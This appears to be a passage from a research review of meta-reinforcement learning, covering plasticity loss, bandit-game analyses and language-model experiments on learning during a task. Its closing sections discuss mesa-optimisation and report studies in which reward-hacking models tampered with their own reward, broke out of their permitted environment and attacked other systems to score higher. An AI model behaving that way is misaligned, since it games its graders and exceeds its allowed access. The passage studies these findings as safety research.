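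Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues demonstrated this kind of damage in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 observations, then updated its network 100,000 times on them before continuing with normal training. The agent never properly recovered, even after it had gathered far more data. In another experiment, an overtrained agent learned badly, but a fresh network learned well from the data that agent had collected, so the fault lay in the overtrained network.

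Their remedy was to reset part or all of the network periodically and keep the stored data. Performance dropped after each reset, then recovered quickly and often went higher than before. This would be hard to copy in language-model training, because most of what the model knows comes from pre-training and the algorithm usually discards the model's attempts soon after using them.

*Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., *Nature*, 2024) showed that the problem also occurs without reinforcement learning. A network learned to distinguish two kinds of image, then another two, and so on. In one setting, its accuracy on a new pair fell from about 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th pair. As training continued, more of the network's units stopped responding, its weights grew and its internal representations became less varied. Continually resetting a tiny fraction of the least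 useful units largely prevented the decline.

Later work links this damage to how the network is trained. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* reports that raising the learning rate again can restore much of a network's ability to form new features. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated control tasks, how random a policy's actions were significantly affected how much plasticity it lost. Exploration may therefore affect a learner's ability to keep learning as well as the data it collects.

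#### Does this happen in language models?

The evidence for language models is more indirect. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models given too much supervised fine-tuning often improved little during reinforcement learning, which they attribute to lost plasticity. They restored much of the improvement by blending the model's weights with the base model's and resetting selected neurons. But blending probably also brings back some of the base model's variety of answers. Because the model trains on its own answers during reinforcement learning, the gain could come from better training data as well as from a more adaptable network.

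Nguyen and colleagues think the rigidity begins in pre-training. They approximated each trained model by assuming that its outputs changed linearly as its weights moved from their starting values. The approximation was very close for four models trained with reinforcement learning and very poor for two trained with supervised fine-tuning. They interpret this as a sign that reinforcement learning mostly reuses features the network already has. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar view, that RLVR mainly strengthens patterns established early in the run.

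But a network may change little because the learning rate was low or the task needed only small adjustments, even if it could change more. Nguyen and colleagues ran a better test, on a small scale. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then trained it with GRPO. Coverage shrank during GRPO, but not when GRPO started from random weights. The more unbalanced the digits were in the first stage, the longer the network took to learn the rare ones. This is good evidence that early training can obstruct later learning, though here the obstruction came from training done before reinforcement learning began.

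Some failures to learn also seem unrelated to a shortage of successes. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that some problems remain unlearned even when the model occasionally solves them and gets rewarded. The cause could be interference from other problems, features the network lacks, or lost plasticity.

To separate these causes, researchers could save copies of a model throughout a long reinforcement learning run and train each copy on the same example solutions to a new task. Every copy would then learn from identical data, whatever its success rate. If later copies learned less, that would be much stronger evidence of damage to the network.

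### When reward rises and then collapses

Reward can also collapse while the model is still training on the same kind of problem. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competitive programming tasks using REINFORCE. In one run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 updates, then fell to almost zero by update 200.

That is a single run, but shorter ones showed the same pattern. Lin trained models in chains of ten 20-update stages, each starting where the last had finished. Within a stage, the success rate typically rose to a peak and then fell. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the average fall was about 17 points under both REINFORCE and GRPO. But GRPO carried more of its progress from one stage to the next, and its chains finished with an average success rate of 20.7%, compared with 11.8% for REINFORCE.

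Lin suggests that training first strengthens useful behaviour and then narrows the policy around fragile patterns that happened to earn reward. Penalties for moving too far from earlier weights or behaviour didn't prevent this. Stopping each stage shortly after the expected peak and starting the next from the best saved copy raised REINFORCE's final average to 22.2% over three runs. The same rule helped GRPO in two of three runs, but the third collapsed in its last stage.

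The models hadn't completely lost the capacity to learn, since the rise and fall recurred in later stages. But success at one point didn't lead to more success later. At update 50 of the long run, the model solved more than three times as many problems as at the start, but more of the same training erased nearly all of that gain.

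## When does a high reward prove that the learner has learned how to learn?

A network that no longer gains from further training may still adapt well during a task, because it does so using its memory, without changing its weights. A high reward can prove that a policy adapts, but only if no policy that ignores feedback could earn as much.

### A game that rewards only learners

Suppose a player has ten pulls on two slot machines, or arms. One arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. A coin toss before each game decides which is which, and the player doesn't see the result.

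A policy that ignores the payouts earns 0.5 per pull on average, because its choices are unrelated to the coin toss. A policy that learns also averages 0.5 on the first pull, but the result shows which arm pays, so the policy earns 1 on each of the other nine. Its average is 9.5 per game, or 0.95 per pull.

An expected reward above 0.5 per pull therefore proves that feedback affects the policy's choices, and the size of the excess measures how much. On any given pull, let a be the probability of choosing the left arm in games where the left arm pays, and b the same probability in games where the right arm pays. Then:

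Expected reward = ½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

If the policy ignores feedback, a equals b and the last term disappears.

A high reward can prove that the learner has learned how to learn only if it is averaged over many games. A policy that always pulls left scores 10 in half of its games and 0 in the rest, so one perfect game is no evidence of learning. Over 100 games, that policy would average about 5, with a standard error of 0.5, so an average of 9.5 would be far too high to be luck.

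To interpret a reward, we have to know what the best policy without feedback would earn on the same tasks. If the left arm always pays, always pulling left earns 1.0 per pull, which is more than the learner earned in the first game but proves nothing about learning. If the left arm pays in 95% of games, always pulling left earns 0.95, the same score that proved learning when the arms were equally likely to pay. A learner that tried left first and switched if it didn't pay would earn 0.995.

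In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) trained networks on the coin-toss version. The networks averaged 9.5 per game, the highest average possible.

### Simple rules that earn the maximum

The network could have earned that score with a simple strategy. A player who stays with an arm after a win and switches after a loss also averages 9.5, and only has to remember the last pull.

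This rule does much worse when the payouts are noisy. Suppose one arm pays 1 on 80% of pulls and the other on 20%. After a pull on the better arm, the rule stays there 80% of the time, and after a pull on the worse arm, it switches 80% of the time. Either way, its next pull is on the better arm with probability 0.8, so it earns an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 per pull, however long it plays.

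A player who knows the two payout rates but not which arm has which rate can do better by keeping a tally. A win on the left arm or a loss on the right is a point for the left, and the opposite results are points for the right. The player pulls whichever arm has more points. After three wins and then a loss on the left arm, the left is still ahead by three points to one, so the player stays with it, whereas the simpler rule switches arms after the loss.

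| Policy | Arms pay 1 and 0, ten pulls | Arms pay 0.8 and 0.2, ten pulls | Arms pay 0.8 and 0.2, long play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Keeps a tally | 0.95 | 0.72 | approaches 0.80 |

So a reward can prove that a policy adapts without showing that it is a good learner. Reward doesn't distinguish the last two policies at all in the first game, and it distinguishes them only slightly over ten noisy pulls.

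### How reinforcement learning trains a learner

Work on this kind of meta-RL usually starts from the experiments in two 2016 papers, *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues). The name RL² refers to using a slow reinforcement learning algorithm to train a fast one.

The slow algorithm, or outer loop, adjusts a recurrent network's weights over thousands of related tasks, using ordinary reinforcement learning. The inner loop runs within a single task, where the policy's behaviour changes because the network's activations change. These activations are the temporary values the network carries from one step to the next.

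The network's inputs are its observations, its last action and the resulting reward. It keeps its memory across repeated attempts at a task, and the researchers clear that memory before the next task. The outer loop maximises the total reward over the task, so a choice that earns little now can be worthwhile if it provides useful information. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, points out that this objective makes fast exploration valuable even though it has no explicit term for exploration.

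#### What the first experiments found

Wang and colleagues trained a small network on 20,000 two-armed games of 100 pulls, with random payout rates for each arm. They fixed the weights and tested it on 300 new games. The network did better than two standard human-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but worse than the Gittins index, which is close to optimal for these games. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance. The published curves average the best five of 100 training settings, so they show the method's best performance rather than its typical performance.

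How the network learned depended on the games it had trained on. In some games the two payout rates always added up to 1, so a pull on either arm gave information about both. Networks trained on these games did better at them than networks trained on unrelated arms, but did worse when the arms were unrelated. In another experiment the payout rates changed during the game, quickly in some games and slowly in others. The network gave more weight to recent results when the rates were changing quickly.

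The strongest evidence of deliberate-looking exploration came from a game with eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but its payout identified the arm that paid 5 (a payout of 0.2, for example, meant arm 2). A player who pulls the eleventh arm once and then the best arm four times earns an average of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. The trained network did this. Without the eleventh arm, the best strategy is to try new arms until one pays 5 and then stay with it, which averages 11. A high reward therefore proves more here than in the two-armed game, because only a player who gives up some reward for information can average more than 11.

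Another experiment copied a 1949 study in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. The network saw two new images in each game and had to find out which one earned a reward. Successful networks picked the right image every time after their first choice. Training rewarded learning in every run, but with the best training settings, only 43% of runs reached this level, and only 26% did with a simpler network.

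Duan and colleagues compared RL² with human-designed methods on games with different numbers of arms and pulls. The table gives average total rewards for some of these games. The greedy method always pulls the arm with the best record so far.

| Game | Random choice | Greedy | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
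| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With ten pulls, the learned policy clearly beat random choice but was barely distinguishable from the greedy method. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² was well ahead of the greedy method but well behind the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it matched the index's performance. So the network was capable of learning better than reinforcement learning had trained it to.

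RL² was also tested in small mazes seen from the inside, with two attempts at each maze. The policy reached the target on 99.3% of first attempts and 99.6% of second attempts, so its success rate showed almost no sign of adaptation. The clearer sign was that its average route shortened from 52.4 steps to 39.1. Extra attempts brought no further improvement, and the policy sometimes forgot where the target was. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the network's initial weights.

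### Why the best policy needs a belief about its task

Duan and colleagues trace the theory behind these results to work on control theory from 1960. The theory treats the unknown task as a hidden part of the situation. The player can't see which arm is better, but past results provide evidence about it. The best policy acts on its belief, which is the probability of each possible task given everything that has happened so far. Researchers call this best policy Bayes-optimal, after Bayes' rule for updating the probabilities.

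In the noisy game, each point for an arm on the tally multiplies the odds that it is the better arm by 4, because the better arm is four times as likely to win as the other, and the worse arm is four times as likely to lose. If the left arm is ahead by two points, those odds are 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. The difference in points is therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the useful information in the history, however long the game has lasted.

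Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that training over many tasks produces near-optimal policies because the network's memory comes to hold sufficient statistics. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on prediction and multi-armed bandit problems. Their trained networks behaved much like Bayes-optimal policies. The internal computations were also similar, in that one system could approximately simulate the other.

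Alver and Precup tested what a network needs to keep in memory in the coin-toss game. They trained a second network and erased its memory after every pull, but from the second pull onward its input included which arm was rewarding. It learned about as quickly as the first network and ended with the same behaviour and score. This suggests that the first network used its memory to identify the current task.

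This kind of learning is narrow because the network selects among possibilities from its training and may have learned nothing useful about any others. Alver and Precup use this to explain why a simulated ant trained to walk forwards couldn't adapt when the task was to walk backwards. A high reward on a family of tasks proves that the learner can adapt within that family.

### When the best policy ignores feedback

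Sometimes even the highest possible reward doesn't require learning. Suppose a safe arm always gives 0, while a risky arm gives 1 on every pull in 10% of games and −1 on every pull in the other 90%. Trying the risky arm once loses 0.8 on average. If that pull gives 1, the player can keep pulling the arm, and this option adds 0.1 to the expected total for each remaining pull. Exploring therefore breaks even in a game of nine pulls and raises the expected total only in longer games. In a game of five pulls, the best policy never pulls the risky arm.

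Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when exploring is worthwhile in a similar game with noisy payouts. The risky arm's value had to vary enough between games, its payouts couldn't be too noisy, and the game had to be long enough for the player to use what it had found out. Networks trained with RL² followed the same pattern, exploring in some conditions and always choosing the safe arm in others.

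Near the boundary, whether a network learned to learn depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their initial weights, in conditions where learning was slightly better than not learning. Some explored and used the results, while others never tried the risky arm. Both strategies earned nearly the same reward, so reward did not reliably show which networks had learned to learn.

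### What else a capable agent must have learned

Some recent theorems draw stronger conclusions from success at many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any sequence of up to n subgoals. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They prove that an observer can then recover a model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. If an action has probability p of leading to a particular result, the error in the estimate of p is at most:

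√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer estimates p by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent must first bet on whether an action will produce a certain result more than k times in 100 tries, then make those tries. If it bets yes when k is below about 70 and no when k is higher, p must be around 0.7. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error in the estimate of p is about 0.105 when n is 51 and about 0.011 when n is 5,001.

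This result shows that the agent has knowledge of its environment, but not that it adapts. The environment in the theorem never changes and the agent sees all of it, so the agent could have learned everything in training and stored it in its weights. Richens and colleagues also caution that the theorem doesn't show the agent uses its model to plan. They prove that no similar result holds for agents that pursue only immediate results, because such agents can achieve their goals perfectly without encoding any of these probabilities.

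*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gets closer to the adaptation claim by considering agents that can't see everything. Suppose the screen goes blank after many pulls of the noisy game, and the agent has to bet on whether the left arm will pay on its next pull. If its memory is the same whether the left arm is the good or the bad one, it must make the same bet in both cases.

Nayebi measures the cost of this as regret, the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent misses. Let q be the share of tests in which the agent's memory fails to separate two histories that call for opposite bets, and let the right bet win with probability at least ½ + γ. Then average regret is at least:

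q × 2γ/(1 + 2γ)

If the two arms succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and the agent remembers nothing about which arm is better, γ is 0.3 and q is 1, so regret is at least 0.375. This agrees with a direct calculation. An agent that has to guess succeeds half the time and the best agent succeeds 80% of the time, so the guesser misses 37.5% of the achievable successes.

An agent with lower regret must therefore remember something about its past. Unlike Richens and colleagues, Nayebi requires only good average performance and allows agents to choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the earlier theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment, and requires them to succeed at a simpler set of goals.

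The proof depends on which tests the agent faces. If one answer is almost always right, an agent can have low regret by always giving it, just as always pulling left does well when the left arm nearly always gives a reward. Nayebi excludes such tests by assumption. Even when the theorem applies, it may require the agent to remember very little, such as a single fact in the coin-toss game.

### Is reward enough to produce learning?

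Silver and colleagues make the broadest version of this argument in *Reward is enough*. They propose that intelligence and its abilities can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In a world as complex as ours, even a reward that looks trivial could require many abilities. An agent rewarded for each round pebble it gathers might have to learn how tides move pebbles, how to use tools and vehicles, and how to persuade people to help.

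The first section described the argument that an agent with limited capacity can't store the right response to every possible life. Uncertainty about the future, which the same work also mentions, can be enough by itself to prevent this. In the coin-toss game, even an agent with unlimited storage can't know the result of a toss that hasn't happened.

Silver and colleagues argue that a reward-maximising agent will have whatever abilities its environment requires. The argument is weaker for an agent that merely earns a high reward, because it may lack the abilities needed to earn the last few per cent. For example, when the left arm pays in 95% of games, a policy that always pulls it earns more than 95% of the maximum without learning. The environment may also not require learning at all, as Lange and Sprekeler's game shows.

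Much of the published criticism addresses a different question, whether a single reward can represent everything we mean by intelligence or by a goal. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that intelligent agents must balance conflicting objectives, and that a single number may not represent these adequately. It also argues that general AI built to maximise one number would be more likely to cause harm. *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that reward maximisation does not explain what we observe about intelligence.

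*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, for some tasks, no reward based only on the current situation and action can express what the designer wants. This result counts most directly against Sutton's older idea that reward can express all goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes that idea from the proposal by Silver and colleagues.

These objections don't affect the coin-toss proof, where the reward is fixed in advance and we ask only what a policy needs to earn it. But *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also raises the question of whether reward can produce the right kind of thinking as well as the right behaviour, and that question does matter here.

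### Is learned learning surprising?

Matthew Botvinick, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the 2016 experiments, later described a second learning algorithm that had emerged inside a network without anyone designing it. In 2020 an account of his remarks set off a debate among AI safety researchers. Some found it alarming that a network could keep learning after its weights were fixed. Others replied that reinforcement learning theory guarantees this, because when the current observation leaves out information a policy needs, the best action depends on earlier observations. On this view, a network that uses past payouts to choose a bandit arm is no stranger than one that uses the ball's position to play Pong.

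The sceptics were right that a successful network's use of feedback is unsurprising, since the coin-toss calculation shows that any policy with a high average must use it. But the theory describes the best policy and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Most of Wang and colleagues' runs on the image task fell short, and Duan and colleagues' networks could have learned better than they did. It was therefore worth showing by experiment that reinforcement learning can find such policies at all.

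Training can produce a second learner even though the outer loop already learns, because the second learner adapts faster. It learns through its activations, which can change completely after a single payout. The outer loop usually changes the weights only after a batch of games, too late to help in the current one. Even if it updated them after every pull, a typical update would be too small to turn an even choice into a near-certain one.

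#### Search and control

The safety concern was mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that is itself an optimiser, possibly with a different goal from the one its designers intended. Whether a network that adapts counts as an optimiser depends on what it does internally. It might search, comparing the likely results of several actions and choosing the best. Or it might only control, like a thermostat, which keeps a room at a set temperature by reacting to the current reading without comparing alternatives.

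The rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss" is a form of control. A network that simulated pulling each arm and compared the expected payouts would be searching, but in the coin-toss game it would choose equally well and earn the same 9.5. The reward therefore provides no evidence about which kind of system training has produced.

Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), from an AI safety company, argues that adaptation of this kind is normal in reinforcement learning. It lists four conditions:

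- The agent's observations carry information about reward.
- They also carry information about its past actions.
- The agent has a memory that lasts.
- It trains on a range of tasks.

Most games and robot tasks meet the first two conditions. Useful agents usually have memory, and those without it can sometimes store information in their surroundings. Even a single maze counts as a range of tasks if the agent starts from a different place each time.

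The last step is the least convincing. An agent that can see where it is in a familiar maze can store the right move for each position, so varying its starting point doesn't require it to learn anything during the task. Variety matters when tasks call for different actions and the agent can't immediately see which task it faces. Conjecture admits that this part of the argument is somewhat pedantic and blurs the line between learning and merely adapting.

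Conjecture is more concerned about search and planning, citing earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues (2019) and Demski (2020). It suggests that larger meta-RL systems will probably learn to plan, partly because of the form of the Bayes-optimal policy:

P(action | history) = Σ over tasks of P(action | task, history) × P(task | history)

The first factor is the chance that an action is best if a particular task is the real one, and the second is the current belief in that task. An agent could approximate the sum by imagining a few likely tasks, working out the best action in each, and weighing the results, which would closely resemble planning. Conjecture accepts that a network might instead learn shortcuts that give similar answers. The noisy two-armed game has such a shortcut, because an agent can find the best choice from a simple tally, without imagining any tasks.

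Wang and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in one of their tasks, where each of two actions usually led to a different room and one room gave rewards far more often than the other. Sometimes an action led to the room it usually didn't, and the network earned a reward there. The network then switched to the other action, which was more likely to lead back to that room, whereas a learner that just repeats rewarded actions would have chosen the same one again. Neuroscientists often treat this pattern as a sign of planning, but a network can also produce it by remembering which room gives more rewards and reacting accordingly, as Wang and colleagues suspect theirs did.

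## Does skill at earning reward carry over to new tasks and new graders?

Reinforcement learning can teach a language model to learn better during a task, and part of that skill carries over to similar tasks. But much of the improvement in recent experiments comes from models solving more problems unaided, and rewarding only correct answers can make a model less likely to learn anything new during the task. A model that learns to cheat one grader, the program or judge that assigns its reward, may also cheat others.

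Most of the language models in earlier sections trained on separate attempts, so they earned no extra reward for a failure that revealed something useful. Three newer training schemes reward a model for using an earlier attempt or a book well.

### Learning from failed attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied meta-RL to a 4-billion-parameter language model. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and a new plan, and it can read both when it restarts from the same position.

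Earlier attempts also get credit for a later success, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt back. Success is worth 10, so a failed first attempt gets about 6 if the second attempt succeeds and 3.6 if only the third does. The actual credit is slightly lower because rewards also shrink with the number of moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the failed first attempt nothing.

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with several ordinary algorithms on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and a simulated online shop. The strongest of the ordinary algorithms was GiGPO, a relative of GRPO.

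| Task | Training | Solved on first attempt | Solved within two | Solved within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Online shop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Online shop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

On two of the three tasks, the model that did better on its first attempt did much worse than the other model by its third. Choosing between them by first-attempt reward would have meant picking the one that benefited less from further attempts.

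Both methods used 24 attempts per task in each update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts have to run one after another.

In the main comparison, only LaMer had a memory of its earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave the GiGPO model the same memory, its success rate within three attempts rose to 47.9% in Sokoban and 60.4% in Minesweeper, but fell to 74.0% in the shop. LaMer still led by 8, 14 and 15 points respectively, so memory explains only part of its advantage.

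The rising success rates alone don't prove that the model learned from its failures, since more attempts mean more chances to succeed. A policy with no memory that had a 44.1% chance of solving any Minesweeper board on each attempt would solve 69% within two attempts and 83% within three, which is better than LaMer did. Real boards differ in difficulty, so a policy without memory would probably do worse, but some of LaMer's gain could still come from trying different things, and its attempts were more varied than the GiGPO model's.

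Changing the contents of the memory gives better evidence. A version of LaMer that kept only its written reflections solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, compared with 34.8% for a version that kept only a record of its moves. In Minesweeper the figures were 80.5% and 69.5%. The text the model reads between attempts clearly matters, although each version was trained separately. A more direct test would be to give one trained model reflections from the wrong board and check whether its later attempts got worse.

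LaMer's advantage also extended to tasks outside its training. On the hardest puzzles, which had more boxes or mines than those in training, it scored about 10 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning in Sokoban and 5 points higher in Minesweeper. In a text simulation of household chores, the researchers trained on four kinds of chore and tested on two others.

| Unfamiliar chore | No reinforcement learning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | LaMer |
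|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and put it away | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Put away two objects | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning also carried over, adding about 15 points on each new task. LaMer scored a further 23 points higher on cooling objects, but it also led by 22 points on cleaning objects, which both models had practised. It may be better at household chores in general without being especially good at learning unfamiliar ones. Cooling an object is also a lot like heating one, which was in the training set.

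### Training one revision at a time

A model could also learn to improve an answer step by step, but training on long chains of revisions takes a lot of compute. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, trained models on single revisions instead. In their method, Exploratory Iteration (ExIt), the model receives a problem and one of its earlier answers, and earns reward according to how much it improves that answer. The new answer can become the starting point for another training task.

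ExIt keeps a store of these starting points and favours those where rewards varied widely across a group of revisions. When rewards are 0 or 1, their variance is J(1 − J), the same expression as in the two-action model, so the method favours tasks that the model solves about half the time. The full version also sometimes prompts the model for a substantially different answer, and adjusts the updates to encourage variety.

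The researchers tested models on competition mathematics, tasks that require calling software tools, and machine-learning competitions. The table shows the quality of a model's first answer separately from the change after revision. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Test | Training | First answer | After revisions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 16 revisions | GRPO | 17.6% | 18.7% | +1.1 |
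| Mathematics, 16 revisions | ExIt | 18.4% | 20.4% | +2.0 |
| Tool use, 4 revisions | GRPO | 74.0% | 73.5% | −0.5 |
| Tool use, 4 revisions | ExIt | 75.2% | 76.4% | +1.2 |
| Machine learning, 16 revisions | GRPO | 38.9% | 48.0% | +9.1 |
| Machine learning, 16 revisions | ExIt | 50.2% | 58.6% | +8.4 |

ExIt's largest advantage was on the machine-learning competitions, and it was already present in the first answer. Revision helped the ExIt model slightly less than it helped the GRPO model there. In mathematics and tool use, ExIt increased the gain from revision, but by less than two points.

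During mathematics training, the answers the model started from had been revised fewer than two times on average, but on most of the mathematics tests, the trained models were still correcting more answers than they spoiled after 16 revisions. A skill learned in single steps can therefore be useful over a longer chain of revisions, even if its effect here was small. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach trained each model in a single domain, so the results don't show whether skill at revising mathematics would help a model revise software.

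### Better learning or better unaided problem solving?

Giving a model a textbook makes it easier to separate what it learns during a task from what it can already do. Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to prove mathematical statements using a textbook. They collected 5,183 problems from 158 books and removed the solutions to the exercises. The model could look at the table of contents, search for keywords and read whole sections while it worked. A second language model compared each finished proof with a hidden solution, and the proof earned the main reward only if it passed all eight separate reviews.

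| | With the textbook | Without a book |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.5% | 55.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 79.5% | 71.7% |

Accuracy with the book rose by 28 points and accuracy without it rose by 16, so more than half of the gain came from better unaided problem solving. The other 12 points came from a change in the effect of having the book, which lowered accuracy by 4.2 points before training and raised it by 7.8 points afterwards.

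Those 12 points may overstate the improvement in learning from text, because the model also had to learn how to operate the search tools. Kong and colleagues changed the books to see what the model was getting from them. With a different book on the same subject, the trained model scored 75.2%. It scored 74.6% when they removed the section a problem came from and the eight sections around it, whereas removing nine sections from elsewhere in the book left accuracy at 79.8%. So more than half of the book's 7.8-point benefit depended on the sections in and around the problem's source, though the model could still get some help from less directly relevant material.

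The skill carried over to a subject the researchers left out of training, probability and statistics, where accuracy with the book rose from 56.8% to 86.7%. For a copy that trained and took the test without books, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 74.1%.

#### A reward for correct answers can discourage study

Kong and colleagues' full method rewards correct proofs and adds a bonus when the model opens the book and then succeeds. It gives less credit when the model consults the book in ways that a copy of the original model rates as unhelpful.

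Without these additions, accuracy with the book still rose from 51.5% to 74.9%, but the model went from opening the book in 36.9% of attempts to 6.7%. Most of the 28-point gain was possible with almost no study. Kong and colleagues suggest that the model needed the book less as it learned to solve more problems alone. The networks in Lange and Sprekeler's game did something similar when exploring would have lost them more reward than it gained.

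With the full method, the model opened the book in 58.4% of attempts and scored 79.5%. With the bonus alone, it opened the book more often, in 79.9% of attempts, but scored lower, at 77.0%. How often a model opens the book is therefore a poor measure of how well it learns from it.

#### Beyond mathematics

The gains on other kinds of tasks were much smaller. On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests repeated searching for information, the textbook-trained model scored 51.9%, up from 50.2% before training. On CL-bench, which tests whether a model can learn from material in its prompt, its score rose from 14.8% to 17.1%.

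Part of the CL-bench gain did not come from studying textbooks, since a model trained without them reached 16.2%. That model fell to 48.6% on BrowseComp-Plus, which is better evidence that practice with the books taught something about searching. But these differences are close to the 2-point variation that Khatri and colleagues saw between repeated training runs, so they are weak evidence for a general ability to learn.

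Although the overall CL-bench score rose, the score on tasks that require following a set procedure fell slightly, from 16.6% to 15.9%. It also fell for every other version the researchers trained. They suggest that practice at proofs rewards finding a valid argument, while these tasks reward carrying out instructions exactly.

### Does reward become the learner's goal?

A model's behaviour on a new task also depends on what training taught it to pursue. A model that tries to solve the problem and one that tries to satisfy the grader behave alike when the grader is reliable, but they may behave very differently when the grader makes mistakes or there is no grader.

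In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't assume a reinforcement learner will pursue reward. Reward changes a learner's weights whether or not the learner has any concept of reward. In the multiplication example, the model could learn the splitting method without knowing that a checking program exists. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their overriding aim.

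He also points out that a reward can affect only a learner that encounters it. Suppose an agent has learned to collect raspberries worth 1 each, and a maze contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent never enters the maze, the blueberry never changes the agent's weights. An agent that understood its own training might stay out deliberately, because earning the 100 would train it to look for blueberries and collect fewer raspberries.

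Critics agreed that reward doesn't have to become the goal but thought Turner underestimated how strongly training pushes toward it. Real graders sometimes reward the wrong thing. When they do, a policy that aims at reward earns more than one that aims at the intended task, so training should gradually favour aiming at reward. These mistakes turn up in ordinary training, so the policy doesn't need an unlikely discovery like the blueberry.

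They also objected to the blueberry example. An agent that can predict how a reward would change its weights can presumably predict the reward too, they argued, and existing systems that plan ahead would pursue it. A defender of Turner replied that such agents choose actions using learned estimates of value, which may not match the real reward. Turner himself expected that an AI might care about reward to some extent, but he objected to the inference that selecting for reward must produce a learner that seeks it.

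That objection seems logically right, since the algorithm has no basis for choosing between two policies that earn the same reward throughout training. It matters more in practice if reward often fails to match success at the intended task, and if the learner finds those mismatches. Researchers can test this by training a model on tasks where cheating earns reward.

### When cheating carries over

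In an early experiment of this kind in 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on tasks with increasingly serious flaws in their grading. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own reward, which they had not been trained to do.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, tested this on a much larger scale. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 environments from real model development that they knew a model could cheat. It learned to cheat in them and then behaved worse in situations outside its training. In simulated security tests, it broke out of the area it was allowed to work in and attacked other systems to get a better score. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The starting model never made unauthorised attacks in these tests.

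The trained model's written reasoning often expressed a strong wish to satisfy the grader or score highly. But the model appeared to behave well when a test had no clear grader or when misbehaving wouldn't have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task.

This is fairly strong evidence that learned cheating can carry over from one grader to another. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens in normal training, where developers try to find and close the loopholes. The comparison with the starting model also doesn't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of a lot of extra reinforcement learning. Comparing the model with a second copy, trained for just as long on the same tasks but with the loopholes closed, would separate the two.

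The result supports Turner's critics, because something close to reward seems to have become a goal. It also fits Turner's claim that training strengthens whatever thinking led to reward. Here, that thinking probably included working out what the grader would accept.

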